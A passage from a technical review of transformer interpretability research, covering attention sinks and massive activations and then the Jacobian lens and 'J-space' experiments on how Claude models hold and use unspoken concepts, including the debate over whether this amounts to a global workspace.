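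Federico Barbero and his colleagues argued in 2025 that sinks limit how much information passes between tokens. Without sinks, many layers of averaging could make all tokens look alike. Suppose two tokens have the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a head adds the average of both to the second. The result is (0.5, 1.5), whose cosine similarity with the first token's vector is 0.32. If 90 per cent of the attention goes to a sink with a value of zero and the rest is split equally between the two tokens, the result is (0.05, 1.05) and the similarity is 0.05.

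The last reading is that sinks and spikes are side effects of softmax and normalisation. This could mean that softmax produces sinks automatically, as a beating heart produces sound. It could also mean that softmax creates a problem that training solves by forming sinks, in which case a sink does something useful, even if a better design would not need it.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved a result that supports the second meaning. In the task he studied, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when it reaches a trigger token, and zero at every other token. The argument for a one-layer model is as follows:

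1. At an ordinary token, the output must be close to zero.
2. If the head gives much attention to tokens with content there, their value vectors must be close to zero.
3. A token's value vector is the same whichever later token reads it.
4. At the trigger, the head needs those value vectors to compute the average, so they can't all be close to zero.
5. The head must therefore put nearly all its attention on the start marker at ordinary tokens.

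As the error approaches zero, the attention on the start marker approaches 100 per cent. For a model with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some ordinary token. Ran-Milo also proved that attention using ReLU instead of softmax can solve the task without a sink, because ReLU can set every weight to zero. His trained models behaved as predicted.

The theorem applies to attention-only models and a task that requires an output of exactly zero. Heads in real models sometimes behave similarly. Barbero's team described a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker. But predicting text may not require any head to output exactly zero.

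### Training models without spikes or sinks

To identify causes, Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They counted an attention head as having a sink if it gave, on average, more than 30 per cent of its attention to a single token in the first half of a 64-token text.

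| Change to the design or training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise what each block adds to the stream as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalisation with a function that treats each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Add a gate to each head that depends on the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
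| Add a gate to each head that does not depend on the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Train only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Train without weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

Attention sinks can form without massive activations. Replacing normalisation with a function that treats each entry separately cut the largest activation by 96 per cent, but sinks became more common. Without normalisation, a spike can no longer shrink the other channels, so something else must make the first token's key stand out.

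The model trained only on later positions seems to show the reverse, with enormous spikes and few sinks. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that sinks help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. However, they measured sinks on 64-token texts, and this model was never trained to predict tokens that early in a text. Its attention there may be a poor guide to its behavior at the positions it was trained on.

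The gates are the most informative test of the do-nothing reading. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number, so a gate close to zero turns the head off without a sink. Zihan Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that gated attention reduces both sinks and massive activations. In the new experiments, sinks almost disappeared when the gate could respond to the current token, but most remained when the gate's setting was fixed. Both versions used softmax, so softmax alone doesn't make sinks inevitable. This is the result we would expect if sinks serve to turn heads off, because a responsive gate can do that instead.

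The results also weaken the claim that models need a sink to limit mixing in order to predict text well. They don't refute the idea that models need some way to limit mixing, because a gate can do this too.

Another way to remove sinks is to change softmax itself. One proposal adds 1 to the denominator, so that the weight of token i with score s_i becomes

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If ten tokens all have a score of −5, ordinary softmax gives each of them 10 per cent of the attention. With the extra 1 in the denominator, the ten together get only 6.3 per cent, and the rest goes to no token. The extra 1 works like an added token whose score and value are both zero.

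Timothée Darcet and his colleagues reported in 2023 that large vision transformers develop unusually large vectors on uninformative background patches. These vectors held less information about their own patch than ordinary ones did, but more about the whole image. When the researchers trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image, the large vectors moved to the registers, and performance stayed the same or improved slightly. The models therefore didn't need the background patches for this purpose, but they still used some tokens to store general information. Storing information is different from doing nothing, so an explanation of sinks in language models may not fit every image model.

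### What a finished model depends on

Mingjie Sun and his colleagues found that setting a handful of massive activations to zero in the trained Llama 2 7B destroyed its performance, while setting them to their average values made almost no difference. The model's performance therefore depends on these values being large, but not on their varying with the text. This supports the view that they act as fixed biases, at least in that model.

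Shi and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to losing the first token's entire input to attention. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on instructions, then zeroed that input in every layer after the spike appears. The average score on five tests fell from 64.4 to 37.9 per cent. On PIQA, which offers two answers to each question, the model scored 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing. When they fine-tuned the model with the zeroing already in place, the average was 62.2 per cent, which avoided about 92 per cent of the drop.

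However, the adapted model may still have had a kind of sink. Qwen3 adds no constants to its keys and values, so a token whose input is all zeros has a key and a value of zero. Its score is then always 0, which adds e⁰ = 1 to the denominator of softmax and nothing to the output, just as in the altered softmax above. The experiment therefore shows that Qwen3-4B can learn to manage without the first token's large, constant vector, but it doesn't show whether the model can manage without somewhere to put unneeded attention.

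Shi and colleagues also found that zeroing only some channels, chosen by their normalisation weights, slightly improved Qwen3-4B, by about half a percentage point on average. They conclude that weakening a sink is better than removing it. However, the same change to Llama-3.1-8B, without retraining, slightly lowered its scores on all five tests.

Adding gates after pretraining can also do harm. When Shi and colleagues introduced gated attention during fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 49.5 per cent on the MMLU exam, compared with 53.6 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Gates can evidently disrupt a model that already relies on sinks, even if they do no harm when a model trains with them from the start.

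Some sinks seem to make a model worse. In the speech models, Anand and colleagues found that fine-tuning created extra sinks on tokens such as the markers around the audio. They removed these extra sinks by adding a penalty for any token whose vector pointed the same way as the first token's. In lip-reading from heavily compressed video, the share of words the model got wrong fell from 45.2 to 34.1 per cent. With little compression, the penalty made almost no difference. The gains may be somewhat inflated because they tried three strengths of penalty and reported the best. The penalty could also have helped by making the tokens easier to tell apart.

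### Depending on something and needing it

The claim that the trained model depends on its massive activations is about one set of parameters. Zero ablation is good evidence for it because the later layers cannot adjust.

Sun and colleagues trained several good models without massive activations. Even one such model is enough to refute the claim that every good model needs them. Ablating existing models couldn't establish that claim, however many were tested, because they might all share the same unnecessary feature. Sun and colleagues gave only one perplexity figure for each design, so differences of 0.1 could be due to chance, and perplexity doesn't measure every ability. Massive activations could still be necessary for something else, such as long calculations, but that claim would need evidence.

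A claim between these two is that sinks are necessary within a particular design. Ran-Milo proves a claim of this kind, that any softmax model that solves his task must have a sink. This is compatible with the success of gated models, which have another way of producing zero. Anyone who reports that sinks are "necessary" should therefore specify the task and the kind of attention.

### Function or by-product?

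On the causal-role account, sinks can have the function of silencing heads in Llama even though a gated model does equally well without them. The gated model's success shows only that sinks are replaceable. Similarly, a hand brake has the function of stopping a bicycle, although other bicycles stop just as well when the rider pedals backwards.

On the selected-effect account, a sink's function depends on why training kept it, and here too the relevant alternatives are those available during that training. Training could not have added a gate to a softmax model built without one. If attending to the first token persisted because it lowered the loss by silencing heads, then silencing heads is its selected-effect function. The gate experiment supports this indirectly, because a gate that silences a head leaves less error for a sink to correct. Copies of an ungated model saved during training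 could be used to test it directly.

The case that massive activations have a function is weaker, because sinks can form without them. In the standard design, they play a causal role by giving attention a nearly constant vector, but it is harder to find a function for their extreme size. Suppose a 4,096-channel vector has one spike and every other entry has size 1. After normalisation, no entry can exceed 64. A spike of 3,818 becomes 63.99 and one of 12,275 becomes 64.00, so the extra size makes almost no difference. The model trained without weight decay reached 12,275, and it had fewer sinks and a worse perplexity than the standard model. Being much larger than the other channels may well have a function, but most of the additional size is probably a by-product.

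## Concepts a model uses without saying them

Massive activations carry almost no information about the text, but other activity has specific content that never appears in the model's output, such as an intermediate step in a calculation. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model might first work out that the animal is a spider, although neither the prompt nor the answer "8" contains the word "spider".

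### Earlier evidence of unspoken steps

Researchers first read a model's unspoken intermediate steps with the logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer activation by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final layer's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier results. Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the unspoken step in two-step questions, then changed the model's answers by patching along the directions they had found. Wendler and colleagues found that models processing other languages had intermediate steps that matched English words.

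Researchers have also tested whether models can compute on tokens that have no relevant content. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained transformers on two algorithmic problems. The models could solve them when a row of dots came before the answer, but not when they had to answer immediately. Each dot adds a position at which every layer computes, and later positions can use the results through attention. The models learned to use the dots only with carefully designed training, so the result shows that transformers can compute this way but not that ordinary chatbots do. Gurnee and colleagues have since found Claude models working out sums while copying unrelated sentences.

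### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wanted to find directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token t. A tiny change there alters the final-layer vector at that token and at every later token t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two vectors. The researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 sequences of text:

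$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They then replaced all the layers after ℓ with this one matrix and applied the usual last steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens form a ranked word list for the activation. Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ, called a lens vector, is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token.

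Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect on a single prompt. Suppose that on a question about spiders' legs, a small push along some direction raises the score of "eight" by 4 and the score of "spider" by 1. On nine other prompts, the same push raises "spider" by 1 and leaves "eight" unchanged. The average effect is 1 for "spider" and 0.4 for "eight", so the lens links the direction more closely to "spider".

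The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. It works well in late layers, but earlier layers may represent the same concept along a different direction, which the Jacobian corrects for. On one two-step question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in progressively later layers. The logit lens also listed "Mars" and "red", but it produced meaningless word fragments in the first 58 per cent of the model's depth.

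Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens found more of the steps in every set, though its lead was modest in two. On two-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction. The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network, which is reasonable because it is meant to find words the model isn't about to say. It doesn't need a second trained model, unlike the natural language autoencoders described earlier.

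### How the J-space is defined

There are more lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so adding and subtracting enough of them can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of all weighted sums of k lens vectors, where the weights are non-negative and k is small, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set nearest to it, and the remainder is the activation minus that component.

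Suppose activations have two dimensions and the lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The nearest point in it to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), which accounts for 90 per cent of the activation's squared length and leaves a remainder of (0, 1). If k is 2, the first two vectors can produce (3, 1) exactly, so the remainder is zero. The size of the J-space component therefore depends on k.

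The researchers chose k by adding lens vectors one at a time until another one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25 vectors. At that setting, the lens vectors explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained.

### Naming a concept on request

In the simplest test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens listed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". They then swapped soccer for rugby. If V holds the two lens vectors and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the activation's coordinates along them are c = V⁺h. With σ exchanging the two coordinates, the edited activation is

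$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

If the coordinates are 5 for "Soccer" and 1 for "Rugby", the edit swaps them by subtracting 4 times the first vector and adding 4 times the second. This leaves everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

This isn't very surprising, because the researchers chose the lens vectors for their effect on output words. For a harder test, they found a direction for each concept without using the lens. They took the average activation after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each direction into its J-space component, which typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the direction's variance, and the remainder. Finally, they scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps.

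| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new concept reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept's direction | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

When they also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder had no effect, so its earlier 5 per cent had come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

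A model can also have a concept available to report when the concept isn't about to appear in its output. In another test, the researchers told the model that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" while the model was processing the question. The model named lightning when its reply reached the point of naming the thought, but not earlier.

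### Holding a concept while writing something else

The researchers then told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers, along with words such as "imagine" and "thoughts". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared at the same place, followed in later layers by "seven", though neither number was in the copied sentence.

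These concepts almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention them. Mentioning a concept without asking the model to do anything with it was nearly as effective as telling the model to concentrate on it, and forbidding the model to think about it also made little difference. The best evidence of control is that, in every model tested, calling the concept irrelevant to the task pushed it well below the level produced by a mention alone.

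Such instructions seem to affect the J-space much more than the rest of the activation. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, the lens score for "python" rose sharply, but a probe for real Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly moved. Across four such tests, imagining the property shifted these probes by at most about one standard deviation, while the real property shifted them by three to six.

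Sums were harder to combine with another task than a concept such as fruit was. When the researchers asked the model to hold two unrelated concepts, both appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict, but a concept and the answer to a sum rarely appeared together. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 95 per cent of trials without the added concept and 72 per cent with it.

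### Unspoken steps that change the answer

In the spider question, the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, similar swaps put the expected new answer first in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. The researchers checked this by also swapping the answers and comparing the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier, as expected if later layers use "spider" to find "8".

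They also built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder worked in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when they held the J-space coordinates fixed. So the remainder influences the answer mostly through the J-space.

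The steps in a longer chain of reasoning can appear in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 immediately, while the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 about eight per cent of the network's depth later, and 49 only near the end. Patching confirmed that these layers mattered for the calculation.

A planned word can also shape the words before it. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens listed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead, so the word before the rhyme changed too.

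### One concept, several uses

If the J-space holds a general representation of France, a single edit to that representation should change the answers to many questions about France. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered correctly for China each time.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, cites this example to argue that different computations use the same representation. But the swap worked far better with countries than with the other subjects tested. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 with countries and none of 48 with numbers. Doubling the swap's strength raised the total to 101.

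Most failures occurred when the original concept had been weak in the J-space before the swap. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words. These results are therefore much stronger evidence of a shared representation for countries than of one for concepts in general.

### What remains when researchers suppress the J-space

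At each token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any word among the ten most likely next tokens, because removing those would interfere with the output directly. About 25 vectors are typically active, so many stayed in place. The intervention was therefore narrower than Anthropic's summary suggests, which describes deleting the J-space entirely.

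With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Other tasks fared very differently:

| Little or no change | Fell well below the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Trivia questions without answer options |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translation |
| Finding an answer within a given passage | Summarising |
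| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
| Finding the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |

Gurnee and colleagues divide the tasks into those that are automatic and those that need flexible reasoning. The trivia result doesn't fit this division neatly, because recalling a fact need not take several steps. Most of the unaffected tasks require the model to choose or locate an answer, while the impaired ones require it to produce one, so that difference may matter too. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

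More targeted tests show that a model can use the same information through the J-space for one task and without it for another. The researchers gave the model Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the question that followed. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens listed "Spanish" about equally often in every task, so the word's presence didn't show whether the model was using it. However, the researchers didn't edit the passage itself, so the model could still have read the language from there.

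An experiment on line length avoids this problem, because the researchers applied the swap at every token. A model that continues text with lines of equal width must track how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 continued such text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed it from F to S. The results were similar across 11 passages.

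A model may need a word's J-space representation to avoid the word, even when it doesn't need that representation to say it. The researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. After they removed "France" from the earlier J-space layers, the model could still name France when asked for the implied country, but it became about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different one. Across 63 such items, changing the vector of another concept of the same kind by an equal amount had a significantly smaller effect.

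### Limits of the lens

Each lens vector belongs to one token, so a concept without a single-token name can be missing or hard to recognise. For one question that depended on photosynthesis, the closest result from the lens was "phot". The researchers tried a second method that builds a vector for a whole word from passages in which that word should come next. This method found longer words more reliably, and replacing the "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" one changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But the method sometimes listed the final answer before the intermediate step, which makes it less useful for tracing a calculation.

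A word list also doesn't show how concepts relate. "Dog", "man" and "bites" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. Some lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. These layers might contain nothing the model could report, or they might contain reportable concepts in a form the averaged Jacobian can't read. The definition of the J-space is also partly arbitrary, since the researchers varied k between experiments. They can't yet predict whether a new task will use the J-space, so calling a task "automatic" because the model can still do it when the J-space is suppressed describes the result without explaining it.

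### Is the J-space a workspace?

Global workspace theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes that work mostly independently and share information through a common channel with limited capacity. Anything in this channel becomes available for speech, reasoning and action. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function. They take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

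Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark but list several ways the model differs from the brain. The human workspace depends on loops that keep activity going, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. People can also hold only three or four items in working memory, whereas the model has about 25 active lens vectors.

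The second difference is smaller than it looks, because related words tend to appear together. After the single word "shark", the lens also listed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, the middle layers together held only about six of them at a time, and any single layer held one or two.

Dehaene and Naccache also objected that the first draft didn't show "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace. In an experiment added later, the researchers blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it settled close to one country or the other. Activity outside the J-space also switched in this way, but later and less sharply.

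They also tested whether the model needs the J-space to connect words that are far apart. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that one starting with "violin" always ends with "river", with irrelevant words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the last word harder to predict when the two words were far apart, but not when they were adjacent.

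Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study possible consciousness in AI are more cautious in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning while others are not. But they distinguish this from two stronger claims: that the available representations form one unified stream, and that this stream works like the workspace in global workspace theory. For example, concepts used in arithmetic and concepts used in creative writing might become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on each other.

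Gurnee and colleagues report two findings that suggest the J-space broadcasts information. First, feed-forward networks in the middle layers amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the model too. Second, some attention heads copy lens vectors between tokens especially well. Switching off the top 1 per cent of these heads cut the rate at which the model named an inserted concept from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads did not lower it. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because average scores can't show whether the heads carry the whole J-space or only parts of it.

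Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, which outsiders cannot examine in the same way. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, has independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, and Anthropic has published its code.

### Activity outside the J-space

At least 90 per cent of the variance in Claude's activations lies outside the J-space by this measure. The share of content outside it may be different, since a few massive activations can dominate the variance in some models. Still, counting sparse autoencoder features gives a similar result. Of the features that don't mainly promote the next word, at most about 15 per cent in any layer aligned closely with a few lens vectors. Many of the others track details such as the loop variable in a piece of code, the first digit of a page range or the headings in a paper.

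Such activity can have a function even though the model can't report it, as with the character count that sets the line breaks. Similarly, people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual system, can guess an object's location with better than chance accuracy while saying they see nothing.

Activity outside the J-space can also have its effect by feeding into it, as the remainders of the concept probes mostly did. The lens will miss some functional activity altogether. Signals along directions to which the unembedding matrix gives little weight get almost no score for any word, but some of these signals regulate the model's confidence.

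The suppression experiments show that the rest of the network does a lot, but they don't show that every part of it contributes. Some parts may be redundant copies, leftovers from training or by-products. To find out which parts contribute, researchers could hold the J-space at its normal values while removing one group of outside features at a time. If removing the page-range feature made the model worse at completing citations, the feature would have a function that researchers might never discover by asking the model about its activity.
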